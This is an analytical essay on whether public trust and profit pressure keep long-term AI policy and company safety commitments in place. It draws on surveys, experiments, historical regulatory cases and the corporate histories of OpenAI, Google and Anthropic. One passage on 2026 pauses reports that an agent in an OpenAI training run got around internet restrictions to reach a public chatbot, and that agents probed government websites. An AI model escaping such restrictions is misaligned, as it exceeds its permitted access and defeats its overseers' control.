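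Support of 50% to 70% for China's ruling party would still be substantial. It should not be compared with the 31% of Americans who trust their government on AI, because the Chinese figure comes from a list experiment about support for a party and the American one from a direct question about trust in a regulator. A fair comparison would use the same statement and method in both countries. Even if everyone in China answered honestly, they would be judging a government whose failures censors often keep out of the news.

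### What a trust figure can tell an analyst

Americans' trust in AI regulation depends heavily on who is president. In 2024, under Biden, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. By February 2026, under Trump, the share had fallen to 61% among Republicans and risen to 74% among Democrats. Because these shifts partly offset each other, the national total rose only five points, from 62% to 67%. Poushter and colleagues also found that, in most of the countries Pew surveyed, supporters of the governing party were more likely than others to trust their country on AI.

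An analyst should ask who trusts an institution as well as how many people do. In two hypothetical countries, 50% of voters trust the AI regulator, and voters are split evenly between two parties. In the first country, 50% of each party's supporters trust the regulator. In the second, 90% of the governing party's supporters do, compared with 10% of the opposition's. Trust in the second country probably depends on which party governs, and would switch sides if the opposition won the next election. In the first country, people are more likely to be judging the regulator itself. This comparison doesn't show whether such broad trust keeps a policy in place.

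Trust figures are much weaker evidence of whether an institution deserves trust. In Pew's survey, 56% of Hungarians trusted their country to regulate AI effectively, slightly above the median, even though their government had published no review of its own AI strategy. Americans had more critical news coverage of their government, and a smaller share trusted it to regulate AI effectively. Low trust can mean that an institution is failing or that journalists are free to report its failures, and an analyst needs evidence from outside the survey to tell which.

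## Whether public trust keeps long-term policy in place

People may accept sacrifices now for benefits later only when they trust the government to deliver those benefits. If so, low trust in AI regulators should make strict AI policy hard to adopt and easy to abandon. Researchers know much more about adoption than about what happens afterwards.

### Impatience or doubt

In February 2008, the political scientists Alan Jacobs and Scott Matthews ran an online experiment to test why voters resist paying now for later benefits (*Does Timing Matter?*, 2008). The 1,067 American adults who took part read that Social Security, the public pension system, would eventually run short of money, forcing large tax increases and benefit cuts. They also read that a reform could prevent this by immediately raising the average worker's payroll tax by $300 a year and cutting the typical pensioner's benefits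 by the same amount. The savings would build up until the system needed them.

Jacobs and Matthews randomly assigned respondents to read that the trouble would arrive in 5, 10 or 40 years. Some also read that experts thought the plan would be easy to carry out, while others read nothing about its chances. In some versions, the reform would prevent larger losses when the delay was longer, so people who waited longer would get more in return.

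On a scale from 0 to 1, average support was 0.45 when the problem was 5 years away, 0.40 at 10 years and 0.35 at 40 years. The gap between 5 and 40 years was about as large as the gap between people with and without a college degree. Larger payoffs for longer waits made no detectable difference.

People might prefer early benefits because they are impatient, because they overlook distant events, or because they doubt that the government will deliver. Overlooking the benefits could not explain the result, since a summary of them stayed on the screen while people answered. To separate impatience from doubt, Jacobs and Matthews compared people who thought the government wasted a lot of tax money with people who thought it wasted less. If impatience were the explanation, delay should have reduced willingness to pay in both groups. In the less trusting group, willingness to pay was 18 points lower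 on a 100-point scale when the benefits were 40 years away instead of 5, but delay had no detectable effect in the more trusting group.

This comparison is much less certain than the overall effect of delay. It covers only 193 people, who had read nothing about the plan's chances and whose promised benefits did not grow with the delay. The 95% range for the difference between the two groups runs from about zero to 50 points. A standard set of three trust questions showed no such pattern, and neither did questions about whether officials were crooked or served special interests. The question about waste fits a reform that asks people for money, but testing several measures makes it more likely that one will show a pattern by chance. Trust also can't be assigned at random, so the difference may arise because trusting people are more patient in general.

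It is also unclear whether reassurance reduces the effect of delay. In the 2008 analysis, reading that experts backed the plan did not detectably reduce it. Jacobs and Matthews later published the study as *Why Do Citizens Discount the Future?* (2012), but in a summary, *Far-sighted policymaking is hard. Here's how to make it easier* (2013), they wrote that reassurance had reduced the effect significantly.

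### Who handles the money

Jacobs and Matthews' next experiments gave stronger evidence because they randomly varied the institution. *Policy Attitudes in Institutional Context* (Jacobs and Matthews 2017) traces voters' doubts to time inconsistency and to "agency loss", where officials pursue their own aims instead of the public's. *Why citizens don't like paying for public goods* (Jacobs and Matthews 2015) summarises the three experiments, which used representative samples of Americans.

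In the first, everyone read about crumbling roads and bridges and a plan to fund repairs by raising the petrol tax a few cents per gallon. Support was one-third higher when local governments or the Army Corps of Engineers would manage the repairs than when Congress would. Among conservatives, support doubled when the plan named local governments instead of Congress. Jacobs and Matthews found that the difference came from how confident people were that each institution would keep its promise.

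The other two experiments tested budget rules. People were more willing to pay when the money would go into a separate account for a stated purpose, whether that was environmental protection or border control. Giving budget decisions to unelected, non-partisan officials did little to reassure them.

That last result is awkward for AI governance, because Reeves ranks independent institutions as the strongest way for a government to bind itself, and Americans told Navigator that they would most trust independent experts to regulate AI. An independent body may bind a government effectively without making voters more willing to pay. Experts might reassure people more when judging whether a model is safe, since that is a different job from spending tax money. But a slowdown in AI has no obvious equivalent of the separate account. If a slowdown works, no disaster happens, and voters cannot easily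 check whether their sacrifice prevented one.

### How well the finding holds up elsewhere

Fairbrother, Arrhenius and colleagues (2021), in *Governing for Future Generations*, surveyed people in Sweden, Spain, South Korea and China about policies to reduce global warming or public debt. Political trust predicted support for these policies more strongly than concern for future generations did. These main results are correlations, and Chinese respondents may have overstated their trust out of fear. Uppsala University's *Trust more important than cost in climate policy* (2025) describes a survey of more than 6,000 people in four European countries. Those with little trust in politicians tended to overestimate what climate policies would cost. Distrust may therefore make people expect a policy to demand a larger sacrifice and be less likely to succeed.

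Other results are less favourable. In a Finnish experiment, 830 people chose between pairs of policies, and those with high and low political trust reacted similarly to delay. But only 87 participants had high trust, so the researchers could easily have missed a moderate difference. *Political trust and redistribution preferences* reports four British experiments and 19 years of Swiss survey data in which trust had a negligible effect on support for redistribution. Redistribution need not involve a long wait, so this does not refute Jacobs and Matthews, but it gives reason for caution about correlations between trust and policy support.

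There is also some evidence that delay itself reduces support for a policy. Barnfield (2024), in *Policy discounting across and beyond the lifespan*, asked 2,405 people in Britain to choose between policies that would save lives. In the oldest group, a policy that would save lives in 100 years was 32 percentage points less likely to be chosen than one that would do so within 10. Support did not drop especially sharply when the benefits would come after respondents could expect to be dead, so selfishness is a poor explanation. The number of lives saved mattered more than the delay. Marginal Revolution's *Time Preference, Parenthood and Policy Preferences* (2024) describes research by Alex Gazmararian, who found in a small sample that couples became more supportive of climate policy after having children.

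All these researchers asked people about proposals, and none followed a policy for decades to see whether it lasted. Social Security itself offers a rough test. The reform Congress passed in 1983 was similar to the one in the experiment. It also raised the full retirement age from 65 to 67, so gradually that the last step applies to people born in 1960 or later. Congress has never reversed the increase, although Americans' trust in the federal government has roughly halved since then. Trust may have helped the reform to pass, but it lasted because pensioners had a strong interest in keeping the system solvent and any reversal needed a new law and more money.

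### Embryo research and modified crops

British law on embryo research is a popular example of a durable rule for a controversial technology. In 1984, a committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock proposed that scientists should stop growing a human embryo after 14 days, and Parliament put this limit into law in 1990. The limit applies earlier if the "primitive streak", the first sign of the body's main axis, appears before then. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) regulates and licenses the research. Warnock defended a fixed number because "everyone can count up to 14", according to BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* (2026).

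For most of that time, however, the rule barely restricted scientists. They became able to grow embryos for 14 days only about ten years ago, according to 许 (2026), *伦理机构建议英国放宽人类胚胎体外培养限制至30天*, a Chinese article based on reporting by the journal *Science*. Until then, the limit resembled Anthropic's promise to pause as it stood before any model came near a threshold.

Once the limit began to stop research, pressure to relax it grew. The HFEA itself has recommended an extension. BioNews' *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days* reports that scientists would have to apply case by case, and that the regulator found public support for a longer limit if research was "robustly regulated". In December 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics (2026) found a strong case for allowing up to 30 days under strict conditions. Critics such as the bioethicist Ben Hurlbut reply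 that the prospect of useful discoveries does not justify removing an ethical limit.

The rule has survived about a decade in which it mattered, and trust is only one possible reason. Changing it requires an act of Parliament, and governments often leave such subjects alone. An opinion piece in PoliticsHome criticised ministers for not formally answering the HFEA's 2023 proposals for updating the wider law. Trust may also be partly a result of the rule. Sarah Devaney, who chaired the Nuffield review, said having a limit had contributed enormously to public trust.

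European policy on genetically modified crops went very differently. In March 1996 British ministers acknowledged that mad cow disease had probably infected people, after years of assurances that beef was safe. Shipments of modified American soybeans began arriving in Europe that autumn. The European Union had already approved several modified crops, but approvals stopped in 1998. In June 1999 five governments said they would block new ones until the EU had stricter rules on labelling and tracing. Approvals resumed in 2004, after the EU had adopted those rules and created a food safety authority. Even so, European farmers have grown only one modified crop on any scale, an insect-resistant maize.

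| | Embryo research in Britain | Modified crops in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Who was exposed | Embryos in a few laboratories | Nearly everyone who bought food |
| Who expected to gain | Patients and would-be parents | Mainly farmers and seed companies |
| Who decided | One parliament | Fifteen governments and the EU institutions |
| Main limit | A fixed number of days | Case-by-case approval |
| Recent scandal | None of similar size | Mad cow disease |

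With so many differences, nobody can tell how much of the contrast was due to trust. Shoppers who saw no benefit for themselves might have rejected modified food even if they had fully trusted the regulators. Opponents also had many more places to block an approval because there were fifteen governments.

The crop case also suggests that not every policy needs trust to last. Distrust ended Europe's policy of approving modified crops, but it then helped keep strict limits in place for more than 25 years. In 2015 the EU let each government ban cultivation on its own territory, and more than half of them did so. Distrust of AI companies could similarly help strict AI rules last, while weakening any policy that depends on people letting those companies continue.

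### The votes on data centres

On 3 November 2026, American voters used local ballots to obstruct the AI industry, siding against data centres in nearly every measure on the subject. CNBC counted 41 such measures in 10 states, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Capital B, in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026), reports that the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, and that opponents cited electricity and water bills, water use and air pollution.

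Distrust probably contributed to the votes against data centres, since most Americans in USC's October poll had no trust at all in big technology companies on the issue. But a resident who believed a developer's promises might still vote against a data centre because it would be noisy and bring the town few jobs. The votes fit the theory of Jacobs and Matthews only where residents doubted promises of lower taxes or new jobs.

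These votes look more like restraint than instability. Residents used a legal procedure, and a company that knows a town's rules can plan around them. The votes would be more destabilising if towns cancelled projects they had already approved, because investors would then doubt other towns' approvals. The votes could also disrupt a national plan that depended on building quickly, such as an American promise to supply allies with computing power.

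The restraint also has little to do with how AI is developed. A developer can build in another county, or win over residents by paying for its own power station, and train the same model. Voters who worry about dangerous AI may welcome the delay, but a measure about water gives them no say over how the computers are used.

### A model of trust and controversy

The experiments treat trust as fixed, whereas scandals can change it quickly. In *Stability of AI Governance Systems*, Lai, Liang and Huang (2026) model mathematically when trust in government AI systems recovers from a controversy. In their model, people's trust depends on other people's opinions and their own baseline trust, and controversy lowers it. Memories of a controversy fade, but one controversy can set off others. Lai and colleagues also assume that trust slightly increases later controversy, because trusted systems attract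 more attention.

For one representative person, with trust T and remembered controversy H, the equations are

T(next) = aT + bH + constant

H(next) = αT + cH + constant.

Here a is the share of trust that carries over to the next period, b is negative because controversy damages trust, and α is the effect of trust on later controversy. The number c combines the memory of old controversies with their tendency to cause new ones. Whether trust recovers depends on the system's two eigenvalues, the factors by which disturbances grow or shrink each period:

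λ = ½ [a + c ± √((a − c)² + 4αb)].

The system returns to its resting point after any shock only if both eigenvalues are below 1 in absolute value. The table uses invented values for two countries, both with a = 0.6, b = −0.05 and α = 0.02. The resting levels are based on a background controversy rate of 0.1 and a memory factor of 0.5, as in the researchers' simulations.

| | High-trust country | Low-trust country |
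|---|---|---|
| Baseline trust, from 0 to 2 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| Resting level of trust | 1.40 | 0.48 |
| Controversy carried over (c) | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Largest eigenvalue | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| Share of a sudden controversy left after ten periods | 59% | 3% |

The high-trust country is fragile because it recovers slowly. If new social media habits made each scandal spread further and raised c to 1.02, the country's largest eigenvalue would also be about 1.02, and even a small disturbance would keep growing. People in the low-trust country expect little of their government and soon return to expecting little after a disturbance. Swapping the two countries' baseline levels of trust would not change their eigenvalues, and neither would a single scandal, however large.

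In Lai and colleagues' model, stability does not depend on the level of trust because they chose linear equations. The constant terms in a linear system affect where it settles but not whether it settles. In reality, a scandal might do more damage where people had trusted the government completely, or a trusted government might get the benefit of the doubt. Lai and colleagues acknowledge that their equations leave out tipping points and that they have not estimated the parameters from data. Their simulations involve only five or ten people. They warn that trust may recover because people stop complaining, even if nobody has repaired the harm. The model contains no policies, so it cannot show whether a law would survive a scandal.

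### The case for distrust

Some people think a healthy democracy needs distrust. Pierre Rosanvallon, a French historian, argues in *Counter-Democracy* (2008) that citizens control governments between elections partly through suspicion organised in watchdogs, protests and courts. England's constitutional limits on the monarchy after 1688 also owed much to distrust, because people who had seen the Stuart kings break their promises wanted Parliament to control the Crown's money.

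Public suspicion can make officials' promises more reliable. Suppose officials would gain 5 units by quietly dropping a safety rule and would lose 20 if someone exposed them. They benefit from dropping it whenever the chance of exposure is below 25%. If a trusting public pays for few audits and the chance is 10%, the expected loss is 2 units, less than the gain, so officials have a reason to drop the rule. If a suspicious public pays for enough auditors and reporters to raise the chance to 40%, the expected loss is 8 units, more than the gain, and the rule is safer.

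Distrust encourages officials to behave well only if people change their minds when the evidence changes. Someone who thinks all officials are crooked will dismiss a clean audit, so officials gain little by behaving well. In the Social Security experiment, general beliefs about crooked officials did not explain who disliked waiting, but the specific belief that the government wasted money apparently did. A government can address a specific doubt, for example by putting the money in a separate account.

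Suspicious citizens also need published information to check whether promises are kept. They can compare the safety frameworks published under California's SB 53 with what companies do, but they can't check the White House's testing framework because it is unpublished. Partisan distrust is a weaker check, because many voters stop looking for broken promises once a president from their own party takes office.

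## Whether profit pressure overrides company commitments

AI companies have made most of the specific promises to hold back dangerous models. Critics expect these promises to fail because shareholders want quick profits. But a company might also break a promise because a rival is catching up, or because it cannot pay for its computers without new investors. These pressures call for different remedies. Giving a careful founder most of the votes could protect a company from impatient shareholders, but it would not remove the competition or the need to pay for computers.

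### What executives sacrifice for a good quarter

Many executives admit to short-termism. Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005), in *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting*, surveyed 401 financial executives in late 2003 and interviewed another 20. Of those surveyed, 78% said they would give up some of their company's value to smooth its earnings; 52% would accept only a small loss, and 26% a moderate or large one. To meet an earnings target, four in five would cut spending on areas such as research, advertising and maintenance, and 55% would delay a new project even if that slightly reduced the company's value.

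Executives cut research to hit earnings targets because share prices can fall sharply when a company misses them. Investors know that most companies can find a few extra cents of profit per share when they need to, so they take a miss as a sign of deeper trouble. Cutting research may protect the share price while making the company worth less in the long run.

Only about one in ten of the executives contacted took part, and many questions were about hypothetical decisions rather than past ones. The survey also came soon after the Enron and WorldCom accounting scandals, when cutting a budget probably sounded more respectable than adjusting the accounts.

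Safety research is an obvious thing for an AI developer to cut before a bad quarter, because it costs money now and its benefits are hard to see. But training a new model also costs money long before it brings in revenue. A company that cared only about this quarter's profit might prefer to postpone a training run, if it could use the chips for something else or stop paying for them. So pressure for quarterly profit is a clearer threat to safety budgets than a reason to train models faster. A company that rushes its next model is more likely to be worried about rivals.

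### Listed and private companies

If the stock market makes companies impatient, listed companies should invest less than similar private ones, whose few owners can watch managers directly. *Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing* (Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist, 2015) tested this by comparing listed and private companies of similar size in the same industry, using about 300,000 yearly records of private American companies from 2001 to 2011. Private companies invested an average of 6.8% of their assets a year, and listed ones 3.7%. Listed companies also responded less to new investment opportunities. The differences were largest in industries where share prices respond most to earnings news, as one would expect if pressure over quarterly earnings caused them.

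Their measure covers buildings and equipment, though, and an AI developer also invests heavily in research. Using corporate tax returns, Naomi Feldman and colleagues found the opposite in *Investment Differences Between Public and Private Firms* (2021). Listed companies invested more than comparable private ones, especially in research and development, and companies devoted a larger share of their investment to research after listing. The two studies used different samples of private companies, so it is hard to say which is the better guide to an AI developer.

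It is also hard to tell whether listing changes a company or whether companies list at a particular stage, perhaps just after their best idea. Bernstein (2015), in *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?*, addressed this by studying only companies that had applied to list. Some went ahead and others withdrew, often because the Nasdaq index fell in the weeks after they applied. A fall in the index should have little direct effect on the quality of a company's later inventions, so Bernstein could treat it as an almost random event that influenced which companies listed.

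After a company went public, other inventors cited its new patents about 40% less than they would have if it had stayed private. Skilled inventors left, and those who stayed produced less valuable work. However, listed companies also hired new inventors and bought more technology from outside, so going public changed how they innovated but did not necessarily reduce their total innovation. For an AI company, the departures may matter more than the drop in patent citations. Engineers who joined because of a safety promise are among the people most likely to object if managers break it, and a listing makes it much easier for them to sell their shares and leave.

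### Doubts about impatient markets

Mark Roe, a law professor at Harvard, thinks critics exaggerate the harm that impatient stock markets do. *How Big Is the Problem of Stock-Market-Driven Short-Termism?* lists the ten most valuable American companies outside finance in 2020, led by Microsoft, Apple, Amazon, Alphabet and Facebook. Investors who cared only about the next quarter would hardly have paid so much for Amazon, which earned little profit for most of its history. *Looking for the Economy-Wide Impact* (Roe, 2022) adds that corporate spending on research has been growing faster than the economy, so the question is whether it is growing fast enough.

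In an article for Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, finance professor Steven Kaplan notes that critics were already accusing American companies of short-termism in the early 1980s. He argues that if they had been right, the damage should have shown up in profits by now, but profits have risen for three decades. This is good evidence that short-termism has not ruined American business as a whole. It is weaker evidence about any one company, since profits can also rise because taxes fall or competition weakens.

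Investors have been patient with AI. In November 2026 they bought a record amount of Anthropic's shares, although Primack (2026) notes in *Anthropic files for its IPO* that the AI giants' revenue is not keeping pace with their spending.

Patient shareholders may not make a company careful, however. Roe (2022), in *What Is Stock Market Short-Termism?*, argues that a longer stock market horizon would do little or nothing about climate change. A company that pollutes does not bear most of the cost, no matter how far ahead its shareholders look.

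The same applies to AI accidents. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion could cut the chance of a disaster from 2% to 1% by delaying a model. The disaster would wipe out the company and do $10 trillion of damage to everyone else. The delay is worth 1% of $1 trillion, or $10 billion, to the shareholders, but $110 billion to society. If it costs $30 billion in lost sales, the shareholders do better without it, even if they plan to hold their shares for fifty years. Pension funds that own shares across the economy would also bear some of the damage outside the company, so they have more reason to want the delay than a founder whose fortune is in one company.

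Roe also doubts the usual remedy, which is to protect boards and executives from the stock market. In *Cures and Their Limits* (2022), he points out that they seem to be sources of short-term thinking themselves. OpenAI's board did not depend on shareholders' votes from the beginning, but the need for money still changed the company.

### OpenAI's search for money

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit, and its founders said that having no financial obligations would help it focus on benefiting people. Within a few years its leaders decided they needed billions of dollars for computers, far more than donors were likely to give. In March 2019 they set up a for-profit subsidiary under the nonprofit's control. Its first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July and much larger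 sums later.

On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit fired Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Investors had no vote. But Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and any employees who followed him, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. Many of them were about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion. Within five days the board agreed to reinstate Altman, and most of its members left.

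The crisis was only partly the victory of profit over safety that people often describe, because the board had explained itself badly and employees had reasons other than money to want Altman back. The law firm WilmerHale, which investigated for OpenAI's new board, concluded in March 2024 that the firing resulted from a breakdown of trust, not concerns about product safety or the company's finances. Still, the crisis showed a limit to nonprofit control. The directors had the legal right to replace the chief executive, but they could not use it if the staff, who could build the same models elsewhere, refused to accept the decision.

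In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan under which the nonprofit would have given up control of the business. Investors had strong leverage. Those who put in $6.6 billion in October 2024 could ask for their money back if the company did not restructure within two years, and a later round of up to $40 billion, led by the Japanese company SoftBank, could shrink to $20 billion without a restructuring. Former employees and others objected to the plan, and OpenAI also had to satisfy the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in those states. In May 2025 OpenAI said that the nonprofit would stay in control.

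The new structure took effect on 28 October 2025. The business became a public benefit corporation, and the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares and the right to more if the share price rises more than tenfold over fifteen years. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest. The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them. Its safety committee can block a model's release, and on safety and security questions the directors must consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' profits. When the structure took effect, almost the same people sat on both boards, so the Foundation's independence depended on their willingness to overrule decisions they had made as company directors.

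Removing the cap also changed who would gain from AGI. If the capped investors could have received at most $1 trillion in total, the nonprofit would have received everything above that amount. It would now receive 26% of the total. This comparison leaves out other parties' claims and the nonprofit's right to extra shares.

| Profits paid out over the company's life | Nonprofit's part under the cap | Foundation's part with 26% |
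|---|---|---|
| $0.5 trillion | Nothing | $0.13 trillion |
| $1.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The Foundation does better under the new arrangement if OpenAI is merely a very successful company, but much worse if AGI brings in enormous profits, the case the cap was designed for. Removing the cap also means that investors always have a financial reason to take further risks, whereas before they would have had none after reaching it.

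OpenAI kept its purpose and its nonprofit's formal control but gave up the limit on profit. It made its largest concessions when it needed to raise money, and its investors were willing to wait many years for a profit but not to accept a cap on it. The need for capital therefore explains OpenAI's history better than investors' impatience does.

### On the stock market

Anthropic became a listed company on 19 November 2026, raising $81.3 billion, more than any previous IPO (CBS News, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*). When it began marketing the offer nine days earlier, it expected a price of $70 to $78 a share (Anthropic, 2026). The shares ended their first day at just over $97 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*), which implies that Anthropic had sold them for about $83. OpenAI filed confidentially for its own listing in June, when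 its valuation was $852 billion (CBS News, *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*), but has not yet sold shares to the public.

A listing reduces the need for capital, at least for a while, but it also adds a share price that everyone can see every day. Anthropic told prospective investors that its third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion, more than twelve times the figure a year earlier. That revenue averages about $185 million a day. If a better model would raise revenue by 5%, releasing it six weeks late would cost the company nearly $390 million, or more than 2% of a quarter's revenue. The executives whom Graham and colleagues surveyed would have worried about a gap of that size. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can appoint directors whom shareholders would not have chosen, but shareholders can still sell their shares.

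Anthropic has not yet reported quarterly results as a listed company, so its record so far provides little evidence of how it will behave under this pressure.

### Google's weapons pledge and Anthropic's pause

In June 2018 Google published AI principles promising not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms. Thousands of its employees had protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used Google's AI to analyse drone footage, and the company had decided not to renew the contract. Google removed the pledge on 4 February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, another senior executive, explained that there was now a global competition for AI leadership, and that democracies and companies that shared their values should work together on AI that supports national security.

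Human Rights Watch replied that the decision to drop the list of forbidden uses showed why voluntary principles are no substitute for binding law. Hassabis and Manyika had a reasonable case for working with democratic armed forces, and many supporters of the entente strategy would accept it. But they did not explain why this work required dropping the whole list instead of narrowing it.

Time inconsistency is a better explanation than financial need for Google's decision to drop the pledge. Google can't have needed the money. On the day it dropped the pledge, its parent company, Alphabet, said it would spend about $75 billion on capital projects in 2025, which it could pay for largely from its own profits. The pledge had helped to calm a revolt by employees whom Google badly wanted to keep. By 2025 the protest was over, rivals were selling AI to the military, and employees had less power.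 Google had fired about 50 of them in April 2024 after protests against a contract with the Israeli government. The pledge lasted almost seven years, and for most of that time military customers were a small part of the market for AI.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training, citing competition from rivals as one reason. Critics answer that a promise means little if it lapses whenever rivals are close. Anthropic also raised $30 billion from private investors that month. Investors would presumably rather not fund a company that might have to stop training, but nobody has shown that they asked for the change.

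Anthropic's argument does have some force if the company is much more careful than its competitors. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post about the later training delay illustrated this with hypothetical numbers. Suppose Anthropic had an 80% chance of developing AI safely in a hurry, the other companies had a 60% chance, and Anthropic had a one-in-three chance of getting there first. The chance of a good outcome would then be 66.7% if Anthropic stayed in the race, compared with 60% if it stopped alone.

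But this calculation leaves out the effect of one more competitor on the others. If Anthropic's presence makes all the companies hurry, and that lowers each one's chance of success by 10 points, staying in gives a 56.7% chance and stopping is better. The argument for continuing therefore depends on how much more careful Anthropic is and how much it speeds up the race. Its managers have a financial reason to overestimate its care and underestimate its effect on the race, and outsiders have no good measure of either.

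### Which pressure was strongest

The next table gives a rough judgement, from the public record, of how much each pressure contributed to these decisions.

| Decision | Impatient shareholders | Rivalry | Need for capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's removal of its profit cap | Weak | Moderate | Strong |
| Google's removal of its weapons pledge | Moderate | Strong | Weak |
| Anthropic's removal of its pause pledge | Weak | Strong | Moderate |

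Rivalry and the need for capital are hard to separate completely, because a company needs so much money mainly to match its rivals' computing power. A rule that slowed every developer would reduce both pressures. Special share classes, trusts and foundations would do little about either, since they protect managers mostly from shareholders. This weakens the case for relying on a company's design alone. Its charter might survive for decades while competition changes what its managers think the charter allows.

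### Pauses in 2026

Companies do sometimes hold back to their own disadvantage. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores. In September, an agent in a training run got around OpenAI's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot service. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that the company then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models and using them with tools. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* links the pause to agents that had also behaved unexpectedly towards government websites. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) dates the pause from 20 September to 1 October.

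It is difficult to know how much these pauses cost. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that in September OpenAI was so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new customers for its $200 subscription. Chips not used for training can often serve customers, so a pause in training costs less when customers are waiting. OpenAI also had good selfish reasons to act, because another escape could have brought lawsuits or new regulation. But it chose to stop training even though it could have tried to fix its restrictions while training continued.

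Siddiqui adds that Altman had told staff that month that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with rival companies. Former researchers were issuing public warnings, and some employees had resigned. Altman's proposal suggests he thought rivalry, more than investors' impatience, stood in the way of a longer pause.

Anthropic postponed its next pretraining run from November to January, a clearer case of restraint because it did not follow an incident. Lotz (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the announcement came less than two weeks after the company's stock market debut, and that Amodei was willing to extend the delay. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making later models more capable.

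Anthropic told new shareholders it was postponing a training run soon after selling them their shares, which is some evidence that the market does not control its decisions. The evidence is limited because the company had just raised enough money to afford a delay, and postponing a training run can also improve a quarter's results.

Readers of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic's delay was real. One suggested that the company might just have finished pretraining other models and would have spent the time on the later stages of training anyway. Another thought an employee would expose the company if it were using the delay as a cover for racing ahead. Embedded evaluators could settle the question if they were allowed to see how the company was using its chips and what it had planned before the announcement.

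Even a real pause may do little to slow AI. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled how much a six-week pause would delay dangerous capabilities. Lifland reports a median delay of only two to three days, about 6% of the pause, though the group thinks its model slightly underestimates the delay. One reason the delay is so short is that Anthropic's other research would continue, with help from existing models.

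The 14-day waiting period could matter more. The group estimates that if developers kept to it throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends as law would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These estimates are medians of very wide ranges, but they still show why how much a company gives up is a poor measure of how much safer it makes everyone else. A six-week delay could lose Anthropic a large part of its lead, yet give safety researchers only a few extra days before the dangerous models arrive.

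In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, objects that Amodei asserts, without much argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job properly. If Amodei is wrong, a company could keep all of its present commitments and still build something it cannot control.

### Audits of voluntary promises

Famous reversals might give a misleading picture, because kept promises get less press coverage. A few researchers have therefore checked long lists of promises. In July 2023 seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including testing models before release and protecting model weights from theft. Nine more companies joined over the next year. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani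 turned the commitments into a detailed scoring guide and looked for public evidence that each company had met them.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. Companies did especially badly on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven of the sixteen scored zero.

These scores measure what companies disclosed. A company that protected its weights well but said nothing, perhaps to avoid helping thieves, would still score zero. Some of the companies had less to report because they had no frontier models. But someone who relied on the promises in 2023 cannot tell whether a silent company kept its word, and publishing at least an outline would have taken very little effort.

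At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised that by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, they would publish frameworks for managing severe risks. Each company was to define the level of risk it would consider intolerable and explain how it would stay below that level. Four more companies joined later. By the end of 2025, twelve of the twenty had published frameworks, several of them after the deadline.

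A company can also publish a weak framework. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Lily Stelling and colleagues (2025) scored all twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best practice among the twelve for every criterion would have scored 52%. At least one developer has already committed to each of those practices on paper, so cost can't fully explain why the others haven't.

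Companies can also disagree with their critics about what they promised. In March 2025, Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public but did not publish a safety report on it until weeks later. In August, sixty British politicians signed a letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google said it was keeping them, and it had described the first release as experimental. The commitments did not say exactly when a company had to publish its test results, so both sides could find support in the text.

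In July 2023, OpenAI made a specific promise to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on the control of superintelligence. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the work, that the team never received anything close to this. Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, resigned that month and wrote that safety had taken second place to "shiny products". Chips were scarce, and any that the safety team used were unavailable for training or running products. Commercial pressure seems to have overridden the commitment within a year, and OpenAI never announced a change.

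None of these audits compares companies under strong commercial pressure with similar companies under weak pressure, so they cannot show that profit pressure caused the failures. Carelessness and vague wording probably explain many of them. The audits do give a starting estimate of how reliable such promises are, and that reliability is well below what a plan lasting decades would need.

### When safety pays

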